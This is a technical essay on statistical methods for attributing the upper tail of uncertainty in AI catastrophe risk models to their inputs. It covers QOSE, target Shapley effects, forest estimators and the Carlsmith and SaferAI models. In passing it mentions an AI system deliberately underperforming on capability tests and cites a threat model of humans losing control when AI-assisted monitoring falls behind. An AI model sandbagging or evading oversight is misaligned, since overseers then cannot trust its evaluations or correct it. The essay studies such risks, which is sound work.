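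To control how often inputs are extreme together in a simulation, an analyst can use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which links inputs the way correlated normal variables are linked. With a correlation of 0.75, if one input is above its 95% quantile, the probability that a second input is also above its 95% quantile is about 44%. At the 99.9% quantile, that probability is only about 21%, and it approaches zero at still higher quantiles. A t copula, based on Student's t distribution, can preserve the link between extreme values. With the same correlation parameter and four degrees of freedom, the probability levels off at about 44%.

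Murray and colleagues mention copulas as an option when modellers can't identify the cause of a dependence, but don't use them in their cyber models. Survey data would rarely show which copula is right, since the top 5% of 42 respondents is only two people. Asking experts about the dependence directly is more practical. For example, modellers could ask them how hard they would expect alignment to be if containment turned out to be nearly impossible.

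Where the common cause is known, the modeller can include it as an input. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests underestimating an AI system's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to have more influence than any other parameter once a model includes it.

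### Expert identity as an input

An analyst who uses one expert per run can treat the choice of expert as an uncertain input, but simply adding it to the list of inputs doesn't work well. In the example where one expert answers 30% for every step and the other answers 90%, each of the six steps has a Shapley share of one sixth, because any one answer reveals the expert. Adding the expert's identity as a seventh input changes every share to one seventh.

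A better approach is to give the model one input for the expert's identity and, for each step, a random number that determines the point in that expert's range. If each expert's ranges are independent, the new inputs are too, and Sobol indices regain their usual meaning.

Suppose an optimist puts the probability of misalignment at either 10% or 30% and the probability of failure to contain at 20%. A pessimist puts misalignment at 70% and failure to contain at either 40% or 80%. Y is then 2% or 6% according to the optimist and 28% or 56% according to the pessimist, and all four values are equally likely.

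| Source of uncertainty | Variance-based Shapley effect | QOSE at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert is right | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| The optimist's range for misalignment | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| The pessimist's range for containment | 15.9% | 31.8% |

Disagreement between the experts contributes the most to both the variance and the upper tail of Y. But the pessimist's own uncertainty matters twice as much for the tail as for the variance, because every high value of Y comes from the pessimist.

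Misalignment can have a low share even though the experts disagree about it, because the identity input now includes their disagreement over both steps. To see which step matters more, the analyst can swap one answer at a time. The pessimist's average risk is 42%. It falls to 14% with the optimist's view of containment, or to 12% with the optimist's view of misalignment instead.

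## Estimating tail attributions from simulation runs

An analyst can compute the indices exactly in small examples because Y takes only a few values or follows a known distribution, but in most risk models has to estimate them from simulation runs. Quantile indices need far more runs than Sobol indices, and the errors in their estimates are harder to measure.

### The shortcut for variance

A first-order Sobol index depends on the variance of E[Y | Xi], which seems to require many runs at each value of Xi. A method called pick-freeze needs only pairs of runs. The analyst runs the model once to get Y, keeps the value of Xi, redraws all the other inputs, and runs the model again to get Y′. If the inputs are independent, then for any fixed Xi the two results are independent and have the same mean, so their product averages E[Y | Xi]². It follows that

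Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | Xi])

In the earlier model where misalignment is 20% or 60% and failure to contain is 10% or 90%, Y averages 30% when misalignment is high and 10% when it is low. The product of the paired results averages (30² + 10²)/2 = 500. Subtracting the squared mean of Y, 20², leaves 100, which is the variance that misalignment explains on its own.

Elie-dit-Cosaque and colleagues point out that the pinball loss has no such formula. Two runs give an unbiased estimate of a squared mean but are too few to locate a 95% quantile. The analyst has to estimate the quantile of Y at each value of Xi, either by simulating more runs at that value or by reusing stored runs with similar values.

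### A nested simulation for six inputs

If the model is fast, simulating more runs is the simplest solution. With six inputs there are 2⁶ = 64 groups that someone might know. Knowing none of them leaves the full loss and knowing all of them leaves zero, so 62 groups need a nested simulation. The steps for the QOSE at the 95% level are:

1. Run the model N_V times with every input drawn at random. Find the 95% quantile of Y and the average pinball loss around it. This is the full loss.
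2. Choose one of the 62 groups of known inputs. The unknown inputs form the group J.
3. Draw one value for each known input and hold these values fixed (the outer draw).
4. Draw the unknown inputs N_I times and run the model each time (the inner draws). Find the 95% quantile of these results and their average pinball loss around it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 N_O times. The average of the losses is c(J).
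6. Do the same for the other 61 groups.
7. For each input i, calculate c(J with i) − c(J) for all 32 groups J that exclude it. Multiply each difference by its Shapley weight, add the results, and divide by the full loss.

| Size of J | Number of groups | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/30 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/60 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/60 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/30 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 |

Demange-Chryst (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, gives the cost of this kind of calculation for d inputs as

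N_V + (2ᵈ − 2) · N_I · N_O

With N_V = 100,000, N_O = 1,000 and N_I = 2,000, the calculation takes 124.1 million runs. Pick-freeze replaces N_I with 2, so variance-based Shapley effects would need only 224,000 runs. A laptop can evaluate a product of six probabilities 124 million times in minutes. If each run took a minute, as it might for a detailed engineering simulation, 124.1 million runs would take about 236 years.

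Each extra input doubles the number of groups. With 20 inputs there are over a million, so analysts usually sample some of the orders in which the inputs could become known. Each order of d inputs requires d − 1 group calculations, so 500 orders of 20 inputs require 9,500. Sampling isn't worthwhile with six inputs, because 13 orders require 65 group calculations and there are only 64 groups.

A pure product of independent, non-negative inputs, such as Carlsmith's model, doesn't need nested simulation. Fixing some inputs multiplies the product of the others by a constant, and the pinball loss scales by the same constant. So c(J) is the product of the known inputs' means times the smallest average loss for the product of the unknown inputs. This takes one ordinary simulation per group, which at 100,000 runs each comes to 6.2 million runs. A model that mixes AND and OR gates generally needs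 the full algorithm.

If the inputs are correlated, the analyst must draw the unknown inputs in step 4 from their distribution given the known ones. This is easy with a Gaussian copula but difficult if the analyst has only a list of joint values.

### Why small inner samples inflate the index

Step 4 uses the same draws to estimate the quantile and the loss around it. The estimated quantile fits those draws better than it would fit new ones, so the loss comes out too low and the input appears to remove more uncertainty than it does. With a single inner draw, the loss is zero and every first-order index is 100%.

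The earlier product of two exponential inputs shows the size of the problem. At the 95% level each input has a first-order QOSA index of 48.2%. If the analyst uses many outer draws, so that only the inner sample causes error, the average estimate is:

| Inner draws | Estimated index |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% |
| 20 | 55.1% |
| 100 | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 48.4% |

More outer draws would reduce the random error in the 66.7% estimate but not its bias. Shapley shares are less sensitive to this bias. With two inputs, if both remaining losses are estimated 13% too low, as they are here with 20 inner draws, the gap between the two shares also shrinks by 13%, so a 63% share becomes about 61%.

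The analyst can reverse the direction of the error by estimating the quantile from one set of inner draws and measuring the loss on a fresh set. On fresh draws, no estimated quantile can have a lower average loss than the true one, so on average the loss is too high and the index too low. Calculating the index both with the same draws and with fresh draws therefore gives two estimates whose averages lie on either side of the true value.

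### Kernel estimates from stored runs

Sometimes an analyst has only stored runs, because the model is slow or its code is private. Maume-Deschamps and Niang use two samples of runs. For each run in the first sample, they find runs in the second with similar values of Xi, give the closest ones the most weight, and take the weighted quantile of their outputs. They then average Y over the first-sample runs where Y exceeds this conditional quantile, which gives the tail average the index requires.

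A setting called the bandwidth determines how close a run must be to count. Setting it too narrow leaves too few runs to estimate each quantile, while setting it too wide mixes runs with different values of Xi. *Estimate of quantile-oriented sensitivity indices* (Browne, Fort and colleagues, 2017) proposed another kernel method at about the same time, but its procedure for choosing the bandwidth is cumbersome.

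Maume-Deschamps and Niang also derive 95% confidence intervals for the first-order index and test them with 100,000 runs of Y = X1 − X2, where both inputs are exponential. At the 99% quantile, the true index of X2 is 6.2%, and their interval runs from 3.1% to 9.4%. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because the proof treats the estimated conditional quantiles as exact. The published intervals are also centred on the true values, which a user wouldn't know.

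A later test supports this suspicion. The interval implies a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 10,000 runs. *Random Forest based Qantile Oriented Sensitivity Analysis indices estimation* found a typical error of 11 points, larger than the index itself, for the same method and model, although it chose the bandwidth differently.

### Random forests

A regression tree sorts runs into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether X1 is at most 0.7. A random forest combines many trees, each grown from a random selection of the runs. An ordinary forest uses only the average of Y within the leaves. To estimate a conditional quantile, the analyst uses the distribution of Y within them.

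The same forest paper compared several estimators on X1 − X2, using 10,000 runs and 100 repetitions. The typical errors at the 99% level, in percentage points, were:

| Method | X1 (true index 79.7%) | X2 (true index 6.2%) | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, combining leaves across trees | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 hour |
| Forest, one leaf at a time | 0.6 | 1.8 | 18 minutes |
| Kernel, Browne and colleagues | 8.4 | 7.1 | 1 hour 55 minutes |
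| Kernel, Maume-Deschamps and Niang | 1.3 | 11 | 2 minutes |

The two forest methods in the table, which minimise the loss directly, did better than versions that first estimate a quantile and then test it on a second sample. About 50 trees were enough. Almost all the remaining error was bias, so an analyst who judged accuracy only by the scatter of repeated estimates would overestimate it.

Accuracy depends heavily on the minimum number of runs in a leaf. For X1, the best minimum was 258 at the 10% level and 27 at the 90% level. This is probably because, once X1 is fixed, high values of Y occur when X2 is near zero, where exponential values are dense and a few runs can locate the quantile. Low values of Y come from X2's long tail, where values are sparse. Many AI risk models have their sparse tail at the top, so they would probably need larger leaves at high levels. An analyst can choose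 the leaf size by testing several sizes on runs left out of each tree.

*Random Forest based Qantile Oriented Sensitivity Analysis indices estimation* also used a separate forest for each input. Wang, Maume-Deschamps and Prieur, who wrote the 2026 slides with Elie-dit-Cosaque, have since published a method that uses a single forest for all inputs.

One change is that the new method chooses splits by pinball loss instead of squared error. An ordinary tree picks the split that most reduces squared error, so it can miss an input that affects only the tail. Suppose Y is always 10% when X1 is low. When X1 is high, Y is 5% nine times in ten and 55% otherwise, which also averages 10%. Splitting on X1 doesn't reduce squared error, but it halves the pinball loss at the 95% level, so the new method would split on X1 immediately.

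The other change, called projection, lets the analyst use one forest to estimate quantiles given any group of inputs. To estimate the quantile of Y when only X1 is known, the analyst follows each tree's splits on X1 and ignores its splits on other inputs, keeping the runs on both sides of those splits. In the slides' example, the splits on X1 narrow 15 runs to 12, then 6, then 2. Two runs are too few to estimate a 95% quantile, so these projected leaves also need a minimum size.

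For models with many inputs, Elie-dit-Cosaque and colleagues sample groups of inputs instead of using every possible group. They count how often the forest splits on each input and weight each group by the lowest count among its members, so groups of influential inputs come up more often. In their simulations, this made the QOSE estimates more accurate.

Tests of QOSE are still modest. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 2,000 runs of a sum of three normal inputs, two of them correlated in some versions. The 2026 slides use the same model, only at the median, to show that the estimates are sensitive to leaf size. The median is the easier case because, although the true shares in this model are the same at every level, the standard error of a 95% quantile is about 1.7 times that of a median for normal outputs. The slides' suggested remedy is to add up the estimated losses over the sampled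 groups and choose the smallest leaf size at which the total stops falling, which is a heuristic with no guarantee.

They list confidence intervals for forest-based estimates of QOSA and QOSE as an open problem. For example, their finding that wind and humidity matter for high ozone levels has no error bars, and it comes from 1,041 measurements, of which only about 104 lie above the 90% quantile.

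Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, help explain why confidence intervals for importance are difficult. They measure the importance of a group of inputs by how much the forest's pinball loss rises without that group. They prove that ordinary intervals work only if the number of runs per tree grows more slowly than the square root of the total number of runs, which suggests at most about 100 runs per tree when there are 10,000 in total. People usually prefer more runs per tree because this improves prediction, but bias then outweighs random error and the intervals fail, although the bias can in principle be corrected. Even with few runs per tree, the proof assumes that Y remains random once all the inputs are known, which isn't true when a fixed formula determines Y.

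We can still test a forest on runs left out of its training. If its conditional 95% quantiles are right, about 5% of those runs should exceed them. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) chooses the forest's settings to bring this proportion close to its target, and reports better results than with default settings or tuning for average error. A forest can pass this test and still be inaccurate, since the proportion can be right overall but wrong at particular values of an input.

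### Rare exceedances

Target Shapley effects, which concern whether Y exceeds a threshold, don't require conditional quantiles, but they do require enough runs above the threshold. By Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb, estimating an exceedance probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs, which produce about 100 exceedances. A 5% event therefore takes 2,000 runs, and a one-in-10,000 event takes a million.

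Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous input values more often than they occur and giving each such run less weight. In the earlier example of six steps that are each 30% or 90%, Y exceeds 50% only if every step is high, which happens in 1 case out of 64. Suppose the analyst draws the high value with probability 90% instead of 50%. All six steps are then high in 53% of runs, and each of these runs counts as (0.5/0.9)⁶ = 0.029 of an exceedance. Multiplying 53% by 0.029 gives 1/64 again. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls from 25% of the true probability to 3%.

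The ideal sampling distribution is the distribution of the inputs given that Y exceeds the threshold, but the analyst doesn't know this distribution in advance. Adaptive versions approach it in stages, by fitting a distribution to the runs with the highest Y and drawing the next batch from it. Demange-Chryst shows that the analyst can reuse these runs to estimate target Shapley effects, and needs no further runs if the method compares each run with its nearest neighbours.

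Nearest neighbours become a poor guide when there are more than about ten inputs, because few runs are then close to each other. In June 2026 Monteiro and colleagues published a method that uses only the runs above the threshold. For a group of inputs u, they rewrite the target index as

p/(1 − p) · (E[f(Xu | Y > t)/f(Xu) | Y > t] − 1)

where p is the probability of exceeding the threshold t and f is a density. In the six-step example with a threshold of 10%, the ratio for one step averages 74/49 over the high runs, and subtracting 1 leaves 25/49, the variance found earlier. The analyst fits the upper density to half the high runs, averages the ratio over the other half, and combines the groups by sampling orders.

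They tested this on a weighted sum of 30 correlated normal inputs that exceeded its threshold about once in 1,000 runs. With 5,000 runs above the threshold, repeated estimates were close to the right values for all but one input, and the estimates for that input had the right order of magnitude. Plain simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce that many above the threshold.

The method did worse on a model of how fast forest fires spread, which has ten inputs and a less regular input distribution. Three ways of fitting the density gave similar shares, but all three missed the reference values. Agreement between estimators is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The method's error bounds, which come from reshuffling the same high runs, measure how much an estimate varies around its own average but not this kind of bias.

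### Noise in 5,000 runs

A simulation with 5,000 runs, like the one from 2022, has 250 runs above the 95% quantile and 50 above the 99% quantile. The number of runs below the true 95% quantile has a mean of 4,750 and a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 15.4. An approximate 95% interval for that quantile therefore extends 1.96 × 15.4 = 30 ranks either way, from the 4,720th value to the 4,780th. For the 99% quantile, the interval extends from the 4,936th value to the 4,964th.

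How far apart those ranks are in Y depends on how stretched the tail is. For the earlier product of two independent lognormal inputs, whose logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the 95% quantile is about 40 times the median, with an interval of roughly 35 to 45 times. The 99% quantile is about 182 times the median, with an interval of 147 to 238 times.

Attributing the tail to inputs is noisier than estimating the tail quantile itself because it divides the runs further. If the analyst sorts 5,000 runs into 20 equal bins by one input, each bin has 250 runs, with 12 or 13 above its 95% quantile and two or three above its 99% quantile. Dividing three inputs into five ranges each gives 125 cells of about 40 runs, so only about two runs lie above each cell's 95% quantile. An analyst who has the model's formula can reduce this noise by running it more times.

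### Checking an estimate

Shapley shares that add up to 100% are no reassurance, because the formula guarantees that total even when every group's loss is wrong. Several other checks are more informative:

- **Known answers.** Run the code on a model with exact indices, such as the lognormal product, using the same sample sizes as the real analysis.
- **A dummy input.** Add a random number that the formula ignores and that is independent of every other input. Its true share is zero. With 20 inner draws and an exponential output, it would get a first-order index of about 13%, and a real input with a similar index would deserve no attention.
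- **Impossible reductions.** Taking away knowledge of an input can't lower the true loss. If c(J with i) comes out below c(J), the difference is estimation error.
- **Nearby levels.** Calculate the shares at 90%, 92.5%, 95%, 97.5% and 99%. A sudden jump at one level may be noise, though real reversals happen too, as in the earlier example where containment overtook misalignment at about the 92% level.

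Bootstrapping helps separate noise from a real change. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the stored runs, allowing repeats, recalculates the shares, and does this several hundred times. In a nested simulation, the analyst resamples the outer draws and keeps each one's inner draws with it. The spread of the results measures random error but not bias.

Resampling the runs also treats the survey answers as fixed. To see how much the attribution depends on who answered, the analyst can resample the 42 respondents and repeat the whole calculation. Any one respondent will be missing from about 36% of these samples, so if one pessimist's answers produce most of the upper tail, the shares will change sharply in the samples that leave that person out.

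## What published AI risk models have done, and what a tail analysis would add

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a quantile-oriented analysis of an AI risk model, using either QOSA indices or quantile-oriented Shapley effects (QOSE). But modellers have looked for the main sources of uncertainty in other ways, and a few of their methods resemble quantile-oriented analysis.

### Safe and dangerous runs

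The economist behind the 2022 simulation compared "safe" runs, where the probability of catastrophe was below 3%, with "dangerous" runs, where it was above 35%, to find out which of the six steps distinguished them. For each step, the economist plotted the values from both groups and compared the two curves by eye. The curves almost coincided for the incentives to build advanced AI. They differed for the difficulty of alignment, where many safe runs but hardly any dangerous ones had a value of 20% or less.

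This is Monte Carlo filtering without a calculated statistic, and the economist drew two different conclusions from it. The essay's summary gives the best way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one as finding out whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, while its conclusion gives it as finding out whether alignment turns out to be easy. With a calculated ranking, the economist would have had to choose between them. The detailed discussion favours containment, but readers can't tell by how much from the curves alone.

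Leaving out the runs between 3% and 35% causes a further problem. Take the earlier example in which misalignment (A) is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and failure to contain (B) is usually 40% but has a 5% chance of being 100%. Call runs below 3% safe and runs above 10% dangerous. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of each input is then:

| Comparison | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|
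| Dangerous runs against safe runs | 100 points | 95 points |
| Dangerous runs against all other runs | 51 points | 97 points |

B is clearly the better guide to which runs exceed 10% once the comparison includes runs that are neither safe nor dangerous. These make up 47.5% of all runs, and in them A is 20% but Y is only 8%. A looks better in the first row because that row leaves them out, and A is 20% in every dangerous run and 2% in every safe one.

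The 3% threshold was also close to the median of the 2022 simulation, so the safe runs were roughly the bottom half of the distribution. Because one low step is enough to make a product low, a comparison with these runs partly measures which steps most often have very low values.

### SaferAI's cyber models

In SaferAI's cyber report, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the increase in expected damage from AI among the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. Because the model multiplies these factors, they work with logarithms, and each factor's share depends only on how much AI multiplies its mean. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per success, total damage would rise eightfold. One third of the increase (log 2/log 8) would be attributed to the number of attackers and two thirds to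 the damage per success.

Those shares would be the same even if the experts had no uncertainty, so they don't measure what drives the spread of the estimates. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine models, and the number of attempts was not the largest in any of them.

For uncertainty itself, the cyber report uses Borgonovo's δ, which measures how much learning an input's value changes the whole distribution of the output. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because inputs can contribute unequally even when no single one is enough to explain the output. In the example of A and B above, misalignment alone explains 81% of the variance of Y, and failure to contain alone explains only 11%.

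The sampling method could also make the factors look more alike in importance than they are. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so knowing one factor's value partly reveals which expert supplied them all. If every expert were certain and no two agreed on any factor, any one value would identify the expert and therefore fix the other values, so all four factors would have the same δ.

Smoothing may also affect the results, because Murray and colleagues estimate their density curves with a rule that smooths more when the standard deviation is larger. A few enormous values can then blur the differences among ordinary ones. Calculating δ from the logarithm of damage would reduce this problem without changing the true value of δ.

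The report describes the upper tail but doesn't attribute it to inputs. The distributions of total risk become flatter as AI capability rises. For ransomware against small companies, the one risk model with human experts, the distribution rescaled by its interquartile range also becomes more heavy-tailed. Estimates from language models simulating experts showed no such pattern for the same risk model.

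The ransomware model is therefore the best candidate for a first tail attribution. Its human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This suggests quantities drive the model's upper tail, but only a calculation could confirm it.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis to find which parameter's uncertainty "weighs the most on upper bounding the level of risk". They don't say which sensitivity measure to use, and the right one depends on whether the upper bound is a quantile or a fixed limit.

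### Carlsmith's model with sliders

In 2023 a team of modellers published an interactive version of Carlsmith's six steps. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and the software can fit a distribution to the reviewers' disagreement. With that option on, about 10% of the resulting catastrophe probabilities are above 17%, and about 5% are above 27%.

The team also showed that as uncertainty around Carlsmith's own estimates grows, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. But the software widens the uncertainty on all six inputs at once, by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the graph can't show which input matters most. A user can move one slider at a time instead, but would then miss the high values that arise only when several steps have high probabilities together.

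### A target index for an intelligence explosion

The closest published work to a tail attribution is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which estimates the chance of a software intelligence explosion rather than of an AI catastrophe. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even though the supply of computing hardware and human researchers stays fixed.

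In this model AI can speed up AI research in two ways. Greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more work on those tasks with the same hardware. Neither can replace the other. If AI can't do some of the tasks, humans doing them will eventually hold up the rest, and if efficiency stands still, the fixed hardware has to cover more and more tasks. Each route has a rate of return:

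Efficiency return = λη/β
Capability return = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

η measures how fast efficiency rises as AI technology improves, and μ measures how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks with the same improvement. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures the extent to which extra research effort speeds up progress instead of duplicating work, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. An explosion occurs only if both returns are above 1.

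Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In a Monte Carlo simulation, 49% of runs produced an explosion. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

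The 45% is a first-order target index, the share of the variance of a yes-or-no output that one input explains alone. If the inputs are independent, the remaining 31% comes from interactions between them, which target Shapley effects would divide among the inputs. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency progress would do the most to settle the question, and that existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

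However, an event that happens in 49% of runs is near the middle of the distribution, and an intelligence explosion isn't itself a catastrophe. The same method would become a tail analysis if the threshold were higher, for example if both returns had to exceed 2. Efficiency would probably matter even more at that threshold, because an efficiency return above 2 is much less likely than a capability return above 2.

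### A protocol for a six-step model

Tadepalli's analysis shows that a modeller can add this kind of attribution to an existing simulation. For a model like Carlsmith's, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. **Start from the decision.** Use target Shapley effects if a rule compares Y with a limit. Use QOSE if someone has to prepare for a level of Y and a shortfall costs more than an excess, and set α from the ratio of those costs. If someone has to make a yes-or-no choice immediately, the mean is enough. Choose α before calculating any shares, because the ranking can change between 90% and 95%.
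2. **Choose the scale.** Calculate the shares from Y itself if harm is proportional to Y. A logarithmic graph is fine for display, but it shouldn't determine the scale of the analysis.
3. **Specify the dependence.** Run the model once with a new expert for each step and once with the same expert for all six. Ask the experts separately what they would expect of the other steps if one turned out to be extremely high.
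4. **Calculate both attributions.** Put the variance-based Shapley effects beside the QOSE at 50% and at the chosen level, and include the first-order indices. Where the inputs are dependent, read the first-order indices as measures of information and don't add them up.
5. **Check the direction.** Compare each step's values in the runs above the chosen quantile with its values in all the other runs.
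6. **Report the errors.** Repeat the simulation to measure random error, and resample the respondents to see how far the answer depends on a few people. Publish the code and the ranges, so that critics can substitute their own.

The combination of results is more informative than any one ranking:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A step has a higher QOSE at 95% than at 50% | It matters more for high values of Y than for typical ones |
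| A step's QOSE differs from its variance share by the same amount at both levels | The two loss functions treat it differently, and the tail has little to do with it |
| A step has a high QOSE but a low first-order QOSA index | Research on this step alone would remove little uncertainty |
| The ranking changes when one expert supplies the whole run | The analyst needs better evidence on how the steps are related |
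| The shares change sharply when the analyst resamples respondents | A few people's answers produce most of the tail |

This would take little work for the 2022 simulation. The economist made the spreadsheet public, and the model multiplies independent steps, so the analysis doesn't require nested simulation. Drawing every input in a run from the same respondent would take more care, because some respondents skipped questions.

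### How the questions shape the tail

The 2022 survey asked experts for a single number per step. Some respondents explained that their real view had two peaks, so no single number expressed it accurately. No attribution can recover the information that this format kept them from giving.

Asking experts for a range helps only partly. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of failing to contain a misaligned AI is about 40%, but allows a 5% chance that containment never works. Asked for a 90% confidence range, the expert might reasonably answer 30% to 50%. SaferAI's method would then fit a Beta distribution with one peak near 40% and practically no chance of a value near 100%. In the earlier example, containment ranked above misalignment at the 95% level only because of that rare value, so misalignment would rank first under the fitted distribution. Modelers can fix this by asking about the exceptional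 case separately and giving it its own branch in the model.

Quantities without a natural ceiling are harder still. SaferAI fits them with a PERT distribution, which has a maximum, and the fitting procedure chooses that maximum to match the expert's range. Suppose an expert's answers imply a 5% chance that damage per attack exceeds $10 million. Two distributions could both match this and be identical below $10 million:

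| Above $10 million | Average of the top 5% | Overall mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to $12 million | $11 million | $3 million | 3.7 |
| Power law, with the chance of exceeding x proportional to x^(−1.5) | $30 million | $3.95 million | 7.6 |

In a product of two independent inputs, the one with the higher ratio of tail average to mean has the larger QOSE. If the number of attackers has a ratio of 5, it ranks above damage under the first distribution and below it under the second. We can't tell from the expert's answers which distribution is right. Under the power law, damage also has infinite variance, so variance-based shares don't exist. QOSE needs only a finite mean, which is an advantage for models of financial loss, although a catastrophe probability can't have infinite variance.

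Murray and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They doubt that experts can intuitively account for rare disasters when they estimate average damage, and they note that decision-makers may want to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than the expected harm.

The models output expected annual damage, so the 99% quantile of that output is a high estimate of damage in an average year, not the damage in the worst year in a hundred. A QOSE calculated from it would attribute uncertainty about that average to the inputs. An analyst interested in disastrous years would also have to simulate the chance events.

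In two of Murray and colleagues' nine models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of 2025. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts thought the AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ones, which lowered the means. A tail attribution would be even more sensitive than the mean to ranges that narrowed for no substantive reason.

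### When the structure is uncertain

Analysts may also disagree about how the inputs combine. Jackson and colleagues observe that both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of key parameters are disputed, and that most work addresses these disputes through narrative discussion instead of explicit probabilities.

The economist tested one structural assumption in a follow-up essay. Carlsmith's product of probabilities ignores timing, so it can't represent the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a dangerous system causes a catastrophe. The new version modeled which would come first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster. The economist fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew only the dates from the survey. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

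Part of that drop is less reassuring than it sounds, because in some runs an unrelated disaster happened first. The result also doesn't show that structure matters more than parameters for the upper tail. In the 2022 simulation, uncertainty about parameters produced values from well under 3% to over 50%, a much wider spread than 3.1 percentage points. The new structure changed the mean, whereas uncertainty about independent inputs does not change it if the inputs' own means stay fixed. To compare effects on the tail, an analyst would need the full distribution under both structures.

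Some theories of how people might lose control of AI don't fit a chain of steps. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a feedback loop in which people rely on AI to help them monitor AI. As long as people can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, the systems help them keep up. If they fall behind, they lose that help, and the loss of control becomes stable. Near the tipping point between keeping and losing control, a small change in an input could decide the outcome, so the input's importance would depend heavily on how close the process is to that point.

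Two models that give identical results can produce different attributions. In the earlier example, Y is the product of two lognormal factors whose logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2. If a modeller splits the more uncertain factor into two independent factors, whose logarithms each have a standard deviation of 1.41, the first factor and the distribution of Y stay the same. But the first factor's variance-based Shapley effect falls from 32% to 24%, because it now shares the largest interaction with two other factors instead of one. Its QOSE at 95% falls only from 22% to 21%.

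If the modeller splits the more uncertain factor into five equal parts instead, each part ranks below the first factor on both measures, and the ranking no longer shows the main source of uncertainty. This could easily happen with Carlsmith's model. Participants in a workshop on the interactive version proposed dividing the alignment step into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. An analyst who compares models with different numbers of steps should therefore calculate shares for the same broad groups of factors in each.

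An analyst can include doubt about a model's structure by treating the choice of model as an input, as with the choice of expert. Suppose the analyst gives 80% weight to a model in which Y is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and 20% weight to one in which Y is equally likely to be 40% or 80%.

| Source of uncertainty | Variance-based Shapley effect | QOSE at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is right | 82% | 75% |
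| Parameters of the lower-risk model | 9% | 5% |
| Parameters of the higher-risk model | 9% | 20% |

Here an analyst who studied only the lower-risk model would miss nearly all of the upper tail. But the shares depend on weights that nobody can measure. Lowering the higher-risk model's weight from 20% to 4% changes the QOSE to 87%, 12% and 1%. The higher-risk model then fits entirely within the top 5% of the distribution, so its own parameters have almost no effect on the loss at that level.

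Giving each structural disagreement its own yes-or-no input, such as whether a solution to alignment could arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe, is also more useful than asking which model is right. Experts can argue about the specific question directly, while the general one is too vague to guide research. The interactive version of Carlsmith's model takes a simpler approach and averages the six-step estimate with broader considerations, using weights the user chooses. This gives a reasonable overall probability, but the average alone doesn't show how far the approaches disagree.

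A list of candidate models can't include one that nobody has thought of. Tadepalli argues that earlier models of AI progress measured research with a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers could replace any brilliant one. Capability isn't an input of its own in such a model, so no sensitivity analysis could have revealed that it was a separate requirement.

### Where risk can be reduced

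An input known exactly has a share of zero under every measure of uncertainty, yet changing it may be the best way to reduce the risk. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers can get unrestricted access to the relevant AI capabilities, because people can still bypass developers' safeguards. Murray and colleagues therefore leave access out as a factor, which amounts to fixing it at 100%, so it adds nothing to the spread of the estimates. But if better safeguards blocked half of attackers' attempts to use AI, they would halve the part of the risk that depends on AI.

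Because Carlsmith's model is a pure product, halving any one of its six probabilities halves Y in every run, and so halves both the mean and the 95% quantile. An input's share of the uncertainty therefore doesn't show how much reducing that input would lower the risk. The best step to work on is the one whose probability people can reduce by a given proportion with the fewest resources, however uncertain that probability is.

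Leverage does vary between inputs when there are alternative routes to the same harm. In the earlier example, an attacker has two ways into a network, which work with probabilities of 30% and 50%, for a combined 65%. Halving the first probability reduces the combined probability to 57.5%, while halving the second reduces it to 47.5%. This calculation doesn't require uncertainty about the inputs either.

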